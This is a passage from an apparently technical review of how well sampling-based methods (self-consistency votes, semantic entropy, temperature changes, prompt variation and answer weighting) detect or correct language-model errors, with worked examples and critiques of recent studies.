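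The method also draws more samples for prompts where its estimate is still uncertain. It needed 59% as many samples as Farquhar and colleagues' method to reach the same AUROC. But a better estimate of the entropy doesn't help when the entropy of a wrong answer really is close to zero.

### Can other signals catch repeated errors?

#### A probe on a second model

Tan and colleagues' own proposal uses a second model to read the first model's answer. This could help because, as mentioned earlier, two models from different companies rarely shared self-consistent errors. The researchers give the question and the answer to the second model, record its internal activations, and train a small classifier on them to predict whether the answer is right. They combine this score with that of a similar classifier on the first model:

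score = (1 − λ) · s₁ + λ · s₂

They choose the weight λ, between 0 and 1, by testing different values on labeled questions.

For self-consistent errors of Llama 3.1 8B on science questions, the second model raised the AUROC from 0.79 to 0.87. When the classifiers were trained on trivia questions instead, the AUROC rose from 0.73 to 0.83. It improved for every combination of model and question set, by 0.01 to 0.10.

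Part of this gain may come from the second model's greater knowledge. In one comparison, the first model was Qwen2.5-7B, whose own classifier had an AUROC of 0.825. With Qwen2.5-72B as the second model, the best λ was 1, so the first model's activations added nothing. But Llama 3.2 3B also helped, even though it is smaller than Qwen2.5-7B and its classifier alone reached only 0.813. Combining these two models' classifiers raised the AUROC to 0.845, which suggests that the models contained partly different information about the errors.

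#### Sensitivity to small changes

Liew, Tan and Abdul Majeed (2026), in *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations*, look for differences in how stably a model has learned an answer. They hypothesize that a fact learned from many contexts is robust to small changes to the model, while an error memorized from a few examples is fragile, even if the model gives both answers with the same confidence.

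Their test uses the gradient, which describes how the weights would have to change to make the answer more probable. The software calculates the gradient g for the main name in the answer, then adds random noise to the numerical representation of the question and calculates a second gradient, g′. The score is

S = ‖g‖ · (1 − cos(g, g′))

It is high if the first gradient is large and the noise changes its direction considerably.

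Liew and colleagues tested this method on questions for which five samples largely agreed. Its AUROC for Llama-2-7B on SQuAD was 0.74, compared with 0.58 for semantic entropy. The method also had the highest AUROC in the other five combinations of model and question set, but it led the next best detector by more than 0.03 only on SQuAD.

The method requires access to the model's weights and works only for answers that contain a name or something similar. Liew and colleagues also warn that it may flag rare true facts, because a model may have memorized these from a few examples too. Their hypothesis suggests that the method would also miss popular myths, since a myth that appears in many contexts should look as stable as a fact.

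#### Training a model to vary its answers

Li and colleagues instead change the model so that its errors vary more. One version trains the model on several wordings of each correct answer. Another trains it to prefer a list of varied wordings to a repetitive one. Although both versions train only for varied wording, the model's wrong answers also became more varied in meaning. After training, the model that had always answered "Orange" to the question about the Broncos gave answers such as deep blue, silver and gold, and black and gold.

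For LLaMA3-8B-Instruct on SQuAD, the second version raised the AUROC of semantic entropy from 0.71 to 0.76. It barely changed the model's accuracy on trivia questions, while the first version reduced accuracy from 69% to 61%. Ordinary fine-tuning on one wording per answer reduced it further, to 56%, so the extra variety didn't cause the loss.

Training may also replace the original error with a new one. At low temperature, the trained model answered that the uniforms were crimson, which is also wrong. Li and colleagues tested whether the trained models' more varied answers could reveal the original models' errors, using the trained models' semantic entropy to judge the original models' answers. This gave a higher AUROC than the original models' own semantic entropy in four of the nine combinations of model and question set, and a lower AUROC in the other five.

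## What does a higher temperature add?

Raising the temperature makes a model's answers more varied without any training. This can change which answer wins a vote, but only if the answer takes more than one token.

### When the answer is a single token

Suppose a model answers a multiple-choice question with a letter alone, and at a temperature of 1 it gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Changing the temperature to T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. At T = 2 this means taking square roots, so the probabilities become about 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19. The ratio between any two options follows a simple rule:

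pᵢ(T) / pⱼ(T) = (pᵢ / pⱼ)^(1/T)

If A is more probable than B, the ratio of their probabilities is above 1. Changing the temperature raises this ratio to a positive power, which keeps it above 1, so the ranking is the same at every temperature. A vote over enough samples returns A, which greedy decoding would have returned with a single call.

A higher temperature only increases the number of samples needed for the vote to settle. At T = 2, A's lead over B falls from 0.30 to 0.14. Halving the lead quadruples the number of samples needed, so this drop of slightly more than half raises it nearly fivefold.

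### When reasoning comes first

Suppose the model can start its reasoning in one of three ways. One has a probability of 0.4 and leads to a wrong answer. The other two each have a probability of 0.3 and lead to the right answer.

| Temperature | Wrong route | Each right route | Right answer in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 61% | 19% | 39% |
| 0.5 | 47% | 26% | 53% |
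| 1 | 40% | 30% | 60% |
| 2 | 37% | 32% | 63% |

The wrong route is the most probable one at every temperature, as the one-token rule requires. But two routes lead to the right answer, and above a temperature of about 0.42 their combined probability is higher than the wrong route's. Below that temperature, the majority answer is wrong.

The same arithmetic can also favor a wrong answer. If the 0.4 route were correct and the other two led to the same wrong answer, greedy decoding would be right and a vote at T = 1 would be wrong. A higher temperature helps when more routes lead to the right answer than to any wrong one. Wang and colleagues hypothesized that this is true of correct reasoning.

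A real reasoning chain involves hundreds of choices, and the temperature applies to each one separately. Changing the temperature can therefore change the ranking of whole chains. Suppose a model begins with "First" 60% of the time, followed by one of three equally likely continuations, and with "Next" 40% of the time, followed by the only possible continuation. At T = 1, the "Next" chain is the most probable, at 40% against 20% for each of the others. At T = 0.25, it falls to 16%, and each of the others rises to 28%.

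### Why the variety isn't new information

All three routes in the example had substantial probability at T = 1, so raising the temperature from 0.25 to 1 brought out alternatives already in the model's distribution and added no new ones. The limit on what samples can reveal therefore applies at every temperature.

A higher temperature also can't selectively restore uncertainty that training has removed. If training has turned a 60–40 split between two one-token answers into 95–5, a temperature of about 7.3 would restore the original split. But it would also turn every other 95–5 split into 60–40, including those where strong confidence is justified. The user would also have to know the original split to choose 7.3.

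In *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?*, Wu and Farnia (2026) gave OLMo, a model with public training data, the first few tokens of passages from that data and compared the variety of its continuations with that of the real ones. They measured variety as an effective number of distinguishable outputs, calculated from a form of entropy. This number was 339 for the training text, 297 for ordinary sampling and 219 for greedy decoding.

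Raising the temperature to about 1.9 made the entropy match that of the training text, but about 7% of the resulting text fell outside the estimated range of the real continuations. The resulting text was also harder for a separate language model to predict than the training text, with an average penalty of 4.94 compared with 4.68.

An invented example shows how two distributions can have the same entropy and still differ. Suppose people in the training text order tea or coffee, but the model has become too sure of tea and also produces nonsense 1% of the time:

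| | Training text | Model at T = 1 | Model at T = 1.65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tea | 60% | 90% | 76% |
| Coffee | 40% | 9% | 19% |
| Nonsense | 0% | 1% | 5% |
| Entropy | 0.67 | 0.36 | 0.67 |

Part of the added entropy comes from nonsense, and tea is still too common.

Wu and Farnia's method keeps the original samples and gives more weight to the underrepresented ones. Its outputs stayed closer to the range of the training text, with about 2% outside it. Their average penalty was 3.71, which Wu and Farnia consider better because it is lower. But if the aim is to match the training text, 3.71 is a worse result, because it is further below the training text's 4.68 than the high-temperature result was above it. Neither method reproduced the distribution on both measures.

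### Does the temperature change the vote?

Nair-Kanneganti, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Increasing LLM Response Trustworthiness Using Voting Ensembles*, found that temperature affected the accuracy and variety of individual answers but rarely changed the vote's final answer. They tested Llama 3 models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters on arithmetic and on extracting facts from heart patients' notes. They don't give figures for how often the final answer changed.

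Their explanation describes each question with two numbers. Bewilderment, η, is the share of samples that give neither the right answer nor the most common wrong one. Deceptiveness, δ, is the share of the remaining samples that give the most common wrong answer. The probability of the right answer is then

(1 − η)(1 − δ)

and that of the most common wrong answer is (1 − η)δ. With enough samples, the vote is right if δ is below one half and wrong if it is above, whatever η is. Nair-Kanneganti and colleagues suggest that the temperature changes η and leaves δ the same.

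The second half of that suggestion can only be approximately true. If the right answer in the one-token example is B, increasing T from 1 to 2 raises η from 0.10 to 0.19 and lowers δ from 0.67 to 0.59. For a one-token answer, δ moves towards one half as the temperature rises but never crosses it, so the outcome of a large vote stays the same. In the three-route example, η is zero throughout, but δ falls from 0.61 at T = 0.25 to 0.40 at T = 1, so the outcome changes. If most questions have a δ far from one half, such reversals will be rare, which would account for what Nair-Kanneganti and colleagues observed.

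They also point out that higher temperatures are useful on questions where nearly all the samples agree. Suppose a model gives the less likely of two one-token answers a probability of 1% on one question and 0.01% on another. At T = 1, ten samples have a 10% chance of including the less likely answer on the first question and a 0.1% chance on the second. At T = 2, the chances are 62% and 9%, so a few samples are much more likely to show a difference between the questions. Anyone with access to the token probabilities could read the 1% and the 0.01% directly.

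### How many patterns do the samples contain?

Repeated runs might still be informative if the model tended to get related questions wrong in the same runs. For example, if a model's answers to five chemistry questions changed together, the questions might depend on the same piece of knowledge. Ali (2026), in *Stochastic Sampling is Epistemically Shallow*, looked for such patterns by comparing 100 runs of one model at temperature 1 with single runs of 24 models at temperature 0.

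The test counts how many independent patterns, or dimensions, stand out from random variation. It uses the eigenvalues of a correlation matrix, each of which measures how much of the variation one pattern accounts for. If n runs on q questions are pure noise, the Marchenko–Pastur law says that for large n and q the eigenvalues stay below about

(1 + √(q/n))²

With 25 questions and 100 runs, for instance, this limit is 2.25, and a larger eigenvalue suggests a real pattern.

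Ali found at most one dimension above the noise within a single model, across five model families and three sets of questions, but four across the 24 models. To check that differences in question difficulty hadn't produced these four, Ali simulated 500 ensembles with matching difficulty but no other structure, and found at most one dimension above the noise.

Conditional independence predicts the single-model result. If the software answers each question separately, the random draws for one question have no connection with those for another, so nothing makes the answers change together. The result confirms that raising the temperature doesn't create such a connection, but finding one would have been surprising. The four dimensions across models are more informative because they show that models differ in more ways than overall ability, although they don't show which model is right on a given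 question.

Ali also describes self-consistency as giving accurate uncertainty for each question. It does measure the spread of the model's answers accurately, but Ding's audit shows that this spread can be a poor guide to the chance of being wrong.

### Variety against accuracy

A higher temperature gives the vote a wider range of answers, but it can make each sample less accurate. The loss is small at moderate settings. *The Effect of Sampling Temperature on Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2024) tested nine models on multiple-choice questions and found no significant change in the accuracy of single answers between temperatures of 0 and 1.

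Voting changes which temperature is best. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Self-Consistency from Dynamic Distributional Alignment Perspective on Answer Aggregation*, tested small open-weight models on mathematics. As the temperature rose, single samples became less accurate, but the vote became more accurate if it had enough samples to settle. The best temperature was then often near 1, but it was lower with fewer samples, because the vote needs more samples to settle when the answers are more spread out.

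One rule adjusts the temperature during sampling, lowering it when the two leading answers are close and raising it when one is far ahead. With 40 samples per question, the rule raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy on a set of competition problems from 36.5% to 38.7%, averaged over ten starting temperatures. At the best starting temperature, accuracy rose only from 40.8% to 41.0%, so the rule mainly made up for poor starting temperatures.

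Lowering the temperature to settle a close vote can also settle it in favor of a wrong answer. In the three-route example, a user who starts at 0.5 may see a near tie. The rule allows at most two reductions of 0.1, which would bring the temperature to 0.3, where the right answer has a probability of only 43%.

#### The best setting for one question

The effect of temperature differs between questions. Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026), in *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, typically drew 1,500 samples per question at each of 16 to 38 temperatures. They tested four models, the largest with 20 billion parameters, on programming, mathematics and questions about what characters in a story believe. Nearly all the questions followed one of two patterns:

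- If greedy decoding was right, the chance of a right answer started at 100% and fell as the temperature rose.
- If greedy decoding was wrong, the chance started at zero, rose to a single peak and then fell.

Some questions of the second kind peaked at a temperature very close to zero. These were usually easy, and a little randomness was enough to get the model away from its wrong greedy answer.

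Orly and colleagues counted a set of samples as successful if at least one was right. By this measure, the best mixture of temperatures was about 10% better than any fixed temperature for at least some numbers of samples. Most of the advantage disappeared when they chose a single temperature to suit the number of samples.

These results apply to tasks with a verifier, such as a program's tests, that can pick out the right sample. A vote is reliable only if the right answer is more common than any wrong one. If a model gives the right answer 1% of the time, 100 samples have a 63% chance of including it, but a vote will almost never choose it if some wrong answer is much more common. A temperature that helps to find a right answer may therefore be too high for a vote.

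#### The best setting for a model

*Optimizing Temperature for Language Models with Multi-Sample Inference* (Du, Yang and Welleck, 2025) reports that the best temperature also depends on how closely a model's training matches the task. With 128 samples per question, the recommended range is roughly 0.9 to 1.1 for models trained specifically for the task and 0.5 to 0.7 for general-purpose models. For a fixed number of samples, accuracy rose to a single peak as temperature increased, then declined. It changed little near the peak, so the temperature doesn't need to be exact.

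The decline at high temperatures can be sudden because the vocabulary is so large. Suppose only one token makes sense at some point in the text. The model gives it a probability of 99.9%, and spreads the other 0.1% evenly over 50,000 unsuitable tokens:

| Temperature | Probability of the suitable token |
|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% |
| 1.2 | 98% |
| 1.5 | 73% |
| 2 | 12% |

Each unsuitable token is still very unlikely at T = 2, but together they account for most of the probability. The figures will differ for real vocabularies, which are less uniform, but the mechanism is the same.

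One bad token also makes later bad tokens more likely. Du and colleagues observed that the entropy of the next token rose slowly with temperature and then shot up. When they made the model follow its greedy text instead, the entropy stayed low at the same high temperatures. So the jump came mostly from the text the model had already written, which had drifted away from anything it could continue sensibly. They use the start of this jump to choose a temperature without needing any correct answers. This avoids most of the damage from noise, but it doesn't test whether the remaining answers are right.

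At very high temperatures, samples can differ mostly in wording. *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) found that at a temperature of 2, some models produced fragmented text whose meaning varied unexpectedly little between runs. Excluding unlikely tokens before each draw can limit the damage. Tan, Wu and Howard (2025), in *p-less Sampling*, set the cutoff at the sum of the squared token probabilities, which in the example above would leave only the suitable token even at T = 2. On mathematics and reasoning questions, this kept three older models accurate at temperatures where other cutoffs often failed. The cutoff removes noise, but the remaining alternatives still come from the same model.

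### Why a detector's score changes

The temperature can also change how well a hallucination detector works, even if the model's knowledge stays the same. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions with a single token. At T = 1, it gives its preferred answer a probability of 99% when that answer is right and 90% when it is wrong. A detector draws ten samples per question and treats more disagreement as more suspicious:

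| Temperature | Preferred answer, when right | Preferred answer, when wrong | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99.99% | 98.8% | 0.56 |
| 1 | 99% | 90% | 0.79 |
| 2 | 91% | 75% | 0.83 |
| 4 | 76% | 63% | 0.71 |

At a low temperature, nearly all sets of ten samples are unanimous, so the detector has little disagreement to measure. At a very high temperature, even well-supported answers vary, and chance obscures the difference between them and weakly supported ones. The model contains the same information in every row, and a detector that read the token probabilities would separate right answers from wrong ones perfectly at any of these temperatures. But if the model also gave its wrong answers a probability of 99%, the AUROC would be 0.5 in every row.

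Tests of semantic entropy show similar changes. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling* (2026), which examines models that issue commands to other software, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 reduced the AUROC by up to 0.09. Raising it from 1 to 1.5 improved the AUROC by up to 0.04, but going further undid the improvement. In one test in *Inv-Entropy* (2025), the AUROC rose from 0.55 at a temperature of 0.3 to 0.77 at 1.4. But *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023), an early paper on the method, found that 0.5 worked best on trivia questions. The best temperature for one detector and task may therefore be poor for another, and detectors tested at different temperatures aren't directly comparable.

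Direct measurements of recall change much less with temperature. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) asked four open-weight models the same 1,094 questions at temperatures of 0 and 1, with all other settings fixed. The share of questions with complete recall changed by at most 0.46 percentage points. Gains on some questions may have offset losses on others, but neither temperature gave the models a detectable overall advantage.

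Using known answers to choose the temperature does add information. In *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling*, Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026) adjusted a single temperature on a set of questions with known answers, using three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Compared with standard fixed temperatures, this made the models' confidence better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. The known answers showed how overconfident the models were on average. A single temperature can correct for that average, but it can't identify which questions a model gets confidently wrong.

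## Does varying the prompt make the evidence more independent?

Changing the prompt gives a model different text to continue, and so a different distribution of answers, whereas changing the temperature changes how it samples answers to the same prompt. Comparing answers across prompts can expose an error that depends on wording, option order, examples, language or an assigned role, but not one that the model makes under every version of the prompt.

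If a user divides the samples equally among K prompts, the vote settles on the mode of the average distribution:

m̄(a) = (1/K) Σₖ m(a | xₖ)

This example reuses the question about the cyclist's average speed, with new invented probabilities. Prompt A asks the question plainly, and the model tends to average the two speeds. Prompt B adds that speed is distance divided by time, which can lead the model to wrongly divide the one-way distance, 30 km, by the four hours of the whole trip. Prompt C rewords A slightly.

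| Answer | A | B | A and B mixed | C | A and C mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 km/h (correct) | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 20 km/h | 50% | 10% | 30% | 55% | 52.5% |
| 7.5 km/h | 10% | 50% | 30% | 5% | 7.5% |

A vote over many samples is wrong under each prompt alone, but right when A and B are mixed, because the wrong votes split between two answers. Mixing A and C doesn't help. If one wrong answer is more probable than the correct one under every prompt, it stays ahead in any mixture of them. Mixing can also turn a correct vote into a wrong one. Suppose the correct answer is 15, and one prompt gives 15 in 60% of samples and 20 in 30%, while another gives 15 in 20% and 20 in 70%. The first prompt alone gets the right answer, but an equal mix of the two gets 20.

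Varying the prompt can also reduce the correlation between samples across questions. Suppose that with each of two prompts, a model always gets 70% of the questions right and always gets the rest wrong. Two samples from the same prompt then have a correlation of 1. Samples from different prompts also have a correlation of 1 if the model fails on the same questions with both prompts, but 0 if the failures are unrelated.

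### Changing the order of the input

The clearest gain comes from a task where the order of the input doesn't affect the answer. Li and Li (2026), in *From Discovery to Decision*, had Qwen3.5-4B sort words and shuffled the input differently for each call. The vote's accuracy rose from 57.4% to 78.5%, while single-sample accuracy hardly changed. As with prompts A and B, the wrong answers had become more scattered.

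Li and Li prove that merging several wrong answers into one can never make a vote more accurate. In one of their calculations, a model gives the correct answer in 30% of calls, no usable answer in 10% and the same wrong answer in the other 60%. A vote over 16 calls is then right 7.4% of the time. If the 60% is spread evenly over 32 wrong answers instead, the vote is right 88.7% of the time. Wrong answers are probably well spread out in sorting tasks, since a list of words can come out wrong in many ways.

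Multiple-choice questions allow fewer different wrong answers, but the order of the options still affects which one a model chooses. Song, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models*, tested twelve models that assign probabilities directly to the options they receive. With the order fixed, these models chose the same option in all eight calls on at least 92% of questions. When the order varied, between 23% and 64% of their initially correct answers became wrong.

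### Paraphrases and translations

Matta and colleagues found that rewording a question can change a model's confidence considerably, but that doesn't mean a vote over rewordings will be more accurate. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Could Thinking Multilingually Empower LLM Reasoning?*, compared repeated prompts, paraphrases and translations on science questions from GPQA. These are the results for random sets of four answers:

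| | Same prompt | Paraphrases | Human translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote accuracy, Qwen2.5-72B | 53.6% | 52.8% | 51.7% |
| Vote accuracy, LLaMA3.1-70B | 49.8% | 51.6% | 48.8% |
| Vote accuracy, R1-Distill-LLaMA-70B | 62.9% | 59.9% | 60.0% |
| At least one answer right, average of the three models | 68.9% | 68.8% | 71.9% |

Translating the prompt into different languages made it more likely that at least one answer was right, but voting on the answers was slightly less accurate than when repeating the same prompt. Gao and colleagues explain that often only a few languages lead to the correct answer while the majority is wrong. For Qwen2.5-72B, adding languages lowered the vote's accuracy.

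The higher chance that at least one answer is right is also weak evidence that other languages bring out extra knowledge, because extra guesses would raise that chance too. On a four-option question, four blind guesses include the right answer 68% of the time, and 17 guesses include it about 99% of the time. Gao and colleagues' models reached only about 90% with 17 languages.

Results were somewhat better in mathematics. *Cross-Lingual Consistency* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested models with 7 to 9 billion parameters in Chinese and English. On a set of Chinese school problems, DeepSeek-Math-7B scored 85.8% with ten votes in Chinese, 77.3% with ten in English and 86.8% with five in each. The paper's headline gain of 9.5 points is relative to English, the weaker language. Across four combinations of model and test set, mixing the two languages beat the better one by 0.8 to 2.8 points.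 Mixing is still useful to someone who doesn't know which language works better. With eleven languages, Gemma2-9B's accuracy peaked at 92.0% after 24 votes and did not reach that level again in 110 votes.

Other work confirms that changing the language makes samples more varied. *ExpLang* (2026) grouped 12 reasoning chains per problem by their core reasoning and found about two more groups on average when the model reasoned in several languages instead of only English. In *Cross-lingual Self-Consistency for Multilingual Reasoning with Language Models* (2026), Qwen-2.5 7B's answers agreed more within a language than across languages. Gao and colleagues' results may differ from the mathematics results because wrong numbers can vary more widely than wrong choices among four options.

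*Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) compared three identical calls with three varied ones on legal documents. Voting over the varied calls raised the accuracy of four models by 0.2 to 1.1 points on the first 30 items. It lowered accuracy for at least two of the models on 93 further items, so the experiment didn't establish a benefit.

### Roles and specialized instructions

Assigning roles to a model can produce different opinions without producing many independent votes. Upravitelev, Solopova and colleagues (*Multiperspectivity as a Resource for Narrative Similarity Prediction*, 2026) asked 31 personas, including a postcolonial critic, a nurse and a pirate, which of two stories was more similar to a third. With Qwen3-14B, a single persona was right about 69% of the time and a vote of all 31 was right about 74% of the time, but the last few voters improved the result little.

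The average correlation between two personas' errors was 0.39 among those with a professional method of interpretation and 0.46 among the everyday characters. By the earlier formula, any number of such voters would be worth at most 2.6 independent votes in the first group and 2.2 in the second. Those limits are a little higher than many of the same-prompt figures reported earlier, but the tasks differ. Upravitelev and colleagues didn't compare the personas with 31 runs of one prompt, so the roles' contribution is unknown.

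How much different roles reduce shared errors also depends on the questions. Ji (2026), in *More Debate, Same Evidence*, gave GPT-5.5 three roles (skeptic, advocate and domain expert) and asked whether a claim followed from a supplied text. The correlation between the skeptic's and the advocate's errors was 0.29 on one test set. It was 0.98 on another, because the panel rejected nearly all the claims in that set, including those the text supported.

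Ji then tried seven rewrites of the role prompts. Of 120 test claims, the panel got 49 wrong under the original prompts and under every rewrite. The best rewrite corrected seven verdicts, all on claims where the original panel had abstained. Ji calls this recalibration, meaning that the panel used the same evidence but moved the line between accepting and rejecting a claim.

Specialized prompts helped in one controlled comparison. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) used 12 model calls to judge each proof. Five calls used a general grading prompt, and the other seven each had their own instructions, such as checking that every theorem's conditions held. The system accepted a proof if at least eight calls approved it.

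For both models in this comparison, Qwen3.5-35B and GPT-OSS-120B, the mixture was more accurate and more reproducible than 12 calls with the best single prompt, even though Naik and colleagues used whichever voting threshold turned out best for the repeated prompt. Putting all the instructions into one long prompt improved little on an ordinary prompt, so making separate calls mattered.

But the prompts drew on information from outside the model. A coding agent refined them and the threshold using 200 proofs that human experts had graded, and Naik and colleagues used another 400 to choose the final version. The experiment shows that well-chosen checks can complement one another, but a user who writes a dozen prompts without graded examples may not get the same gain.

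### Prompt mixing in competition mathematics

*Model Capability Dominates* (Nitarach, 2026) tested prompt mixing in AIMO 3, a competition in which programs solve 50 olympiad-level problems. The main model, gpt-oss-120b, could run Python code. It made eight attempts per problem, and the system chose an answer by a vote that gave confident attempts more weight. If four attempts agreed early, the system cancelled the rest.

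The original prompt told the model to explore, plan, solve and verify. Three alternatives told it to start with small cases, work backwards, or classify the problem first. Used for all eight attempts, these scored 37, 39 and 36. The table gives the results for mixtures and temperatures:

| Prompts for the eight attempts | Temperature | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| All original | 1.0 | 39.3 (average of 21 runs) |
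| 5 original, 1 of each alternative | 1.0 | 40 |
| 3 original, 5 alternatives | 1.0 | 40 |
| 2 of each | 1.0 | 38 |
| All original | 0.5 | 38 |
| 2 of each | 0.5 | 36 |
| All original | 0.8 | 40 |
| All original | 1.2 | 37 |

Nitarach concludes that a temperature of 1 provides enough variety, and that weaker prompts lower accuracy more than their variety raises it. The test at temperature 0.5 was meant to favor mixing, since samples vary less there, but the mix of prompts still scored lower than the original prompt.

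These differences are too small to rank the settings. The 21 identical runs ranged from 34 to 42, with a standard deviation of 1.7, and each alternative in the table had only one run. A single run therefore estimates a setting's true average only to within about 3.5 problems either way. The results make a large gain from mixing unlikely, but they don't rule out a gain or loss of one or two problems. They also don't show that a temperature of 1 is better than 0.8, and the run at 1.2 also used a different cutoff for unlikely tokens. A single run can mislead. A prompt that told the model to start with code scored 41 on its first run, then 38 and 34.

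#### Why the correlations came out negative

Nitarach also reports that the correlation between attempts was negative on all 19 problem runs where it could be computed, and infers that varied prompts had nothing left to decorrelate. If v of N attempts at a problem are right and p̂ = v/N, the estimate is

r̂ = [v(v − 1) / (N(N − 1)) − p̂²] / [p̂(1 − p̂)]

The first term is the share of pairs in which both attempts are right, and p̂² is the share expected if attempts are independent. But p̂ comes from the same attempts, and the top of the fraction simplifies to −p̂(1 − p̂)/(N − 1). The estimate is therefore always

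r̂ = −1 / (N − 1)

With eight attempts, the correlation is −0.143 whether two or five are right, because setting aside one right attempt leaves a smaller share of right ones among the rest. All 19 reported values, from −0.5 to −0.067, depend only on the number of attempts, so they don't measure the model's behavior. The formula doesn't use the values of wrong answers, although Nitarach attributes the results to wrong answers scattering over many values.

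Even a sound estimate of this kind wouldn't contradict a high correlation across questions. It compares attempts with the success rate on their own problem, and if attempts are conditionally independent, that correlation should be near zero. The formula is also undefined when a problem's attempts are all right or all wrong, so the estimate leaves out the problems that contribute most to the correlation across questions. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at each of ten problems. It gets six problems right every time, two wrong every time, and two right in four attempts. The estimate covers only the last two problems and is −0.143 for each, while the correlation across all ten is about 0.73.

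The competition scores suggest that runs tended to fail on the same problems. If a run had the same 79% chance of solving every problem, scores would have a standard deviation of about 2.9. The observed 1.7 implies a correlation of roughly 0.66 between two runs' results on the same problem. So there may have been shared errors that a better set of prompts could have reduced, even though these three alternatives didn't.

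### Choosing different examples

The examples in a prompt can change the effect of raising the temperature. In *Stable LLM Ensemble*, Niimi (2025) asked Llama-3.1-8B to predict the star ratings of 1,000 restaurant reviews. Each of five prompts contained a different example review with its rating, and the system took the median of the five predictions. Niimi chose the examples either at random or by sorting a pool of reviews into five groups of similar content and taking the most typical review from each.

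| Accuracy of the median | Temperature 0.8 | Temperature 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Random examples | 73.5% | 71.8% |
| Representative examples | 71.4% | 76.2% |

With representative examples, the higher temperature improved the median prediction, although it lowered the average accuracy of the individual predictions from 70.7% to 61.0%. One prompt gave the right answer only 27.5% of the time, but one bad prediction need not change the median. Niimi suggests that representative examples keep the predictions close enough together for this to work.

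The experiment used only one random and one representative set of examples, with one draw per prompt, so the pattern may be specific to those reviews. It also lacked a comparison with five draws from a single prompt. Each rating was one token, so the temperature couldn't change which rating was most probable for any one prompt. The gain must have come from how the five varied predictions combined, possibly with luck in the draws.

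### New wording and new evidence

Paraphrasing a question, translating it or assigning the model a role doesn't change the model's weights or the facts in the question. Samples from many prompts can reveal more about what the model has learned than samples from one prompt, but they can't add facts that neither the model nor the prompts contain. Including examples with known ratings in the prompt, or instructions refined on graded proofs, adds some information because someone used correct answers to write them.

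A retrieved document can add much more. Ji contrasts recalibration with evidence expansion, in which a new source or inference enters the discussion. The model that always answered "Orange" when asked about the Broncos' uniforms might give that answer however the question is worded, but a match report describing white uniforms would give it a reason to change its answer. If every sample receives the same report, a mistake in it can affect them all. Giving different samples different documents reduces this risk only if the documents don't copy from one another.

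Rerunning a research agent doesn't guarantee that it will find the evidence it missed. *PANINI-DR* (2026) tested an agent called SLEUTH on 150 research questions. Single runs averaged 55.5%, and a vote over eight runs reached 64.7%. Choosing a correct run whenever there was one would have given only 70.0%. A different research system reached 73.3% with slightly less computation. The two systems differ in several ways, so the comparison doesn't show that better documents alone caused the gain.

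## Can a correct minority answer be picked out from the samples?

The correct answer is often among the samples even when it loses the vote. A model that gives the cyclist's correct speed, 15 km/h, in 30% of samples has a 97% chance of giving it at least once in ten, yet a vote over a hundred samples almost always returns the wrong answer, 20. Coverage is the chance that at least one of k samples is right, which is 1 − (1 − p)^k for a question with success probability p. Its average over a test is the accuracy of a perfect selector, one that always picks a correct sample when there is one.

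To estimate coverage, researchers draw N samples, count the c correct ones, and calculate how often a random k of the N would include at least one of them:

coverage = 1 − C(N − c, k) / C(N, k)

If two of ten samples are right, a random five of the ten include at least one right answer with probability 1 − C(8, 5)/C(10, 5), or about 78%, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n.

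In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 128 competition problems. Coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct sample, rose from 82.9% with 100 samples to 98.4% with 10,000. They also tried three ways to choose an answer from the samples, a majority vote and two methods that used scores from a separate grading model. The best of the three improved only from 40.5% to 41.4% over the same range.

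Some of that coverage is probably luck, because the answer key covers only the final answer. The tiny model Pythia-160M was right in 0.27% of single attempts but reached 57% coverage with 10,000 attempts. Brown and colleagues read 105 of Llama's chains with correct final answers and found valid reasoning in over 90%, but those chains came from the easier grade-school problems.

The gap between the vote's accuracy and coverage is smaller with newer models and fewer samples. In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, Ma and Zhang (2026) tested three open reasoning models on 150 recent competition problems. A vote over 16 samples was right 78.4% of the time, and coverage was 87.7%. The correct answer appeared among the samples in 43% of the cases where the vote was wrong, so even a perfect selector would have corrected fewer than half of the errors.

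### Weighting the votes

A minority answer can win if some votes count more than others. Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025) prove in *Beyond Majority Voting* that equal weights are best if all voters are equally accurate and their votes are independent given the correct answer. They apply this result to repeated samples from one model, but those samples are independent given the question, which is a different condition.

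Whether the minority answer is more likely to be right depends on the model. Take the earlier two-option model that is always right on four sevenths of the questions and right 30% of the time on the others. If its 25 samples disagree at all, the question must be of the second kind, and the minority answer is probably right. Choosing the minority whenever the samples disagree would raise accuracy from about 58% to 99%. The same rule would sharply lower accuracy for the other model, which is right 90% of the time on easy questions and 10% on hard ones. A user would need questions with known answers to tell which rule to use.

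Other weights come from the individual samples. Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, had a model rate each of its own sampled answers as 0 or 1, and took the probability of a 1 as that sample's confidence, c. The weight of sample i is

wᵢ = exp(cᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(cⱼ / τ)

A large τ gives the samples nearly equal weights, while with a very small τ the most confident sample determines the answer. If three samples give 15 and five give 20, the answer 15 wins by 6 to 5 when each of its samples has twice the weight of each of the others.

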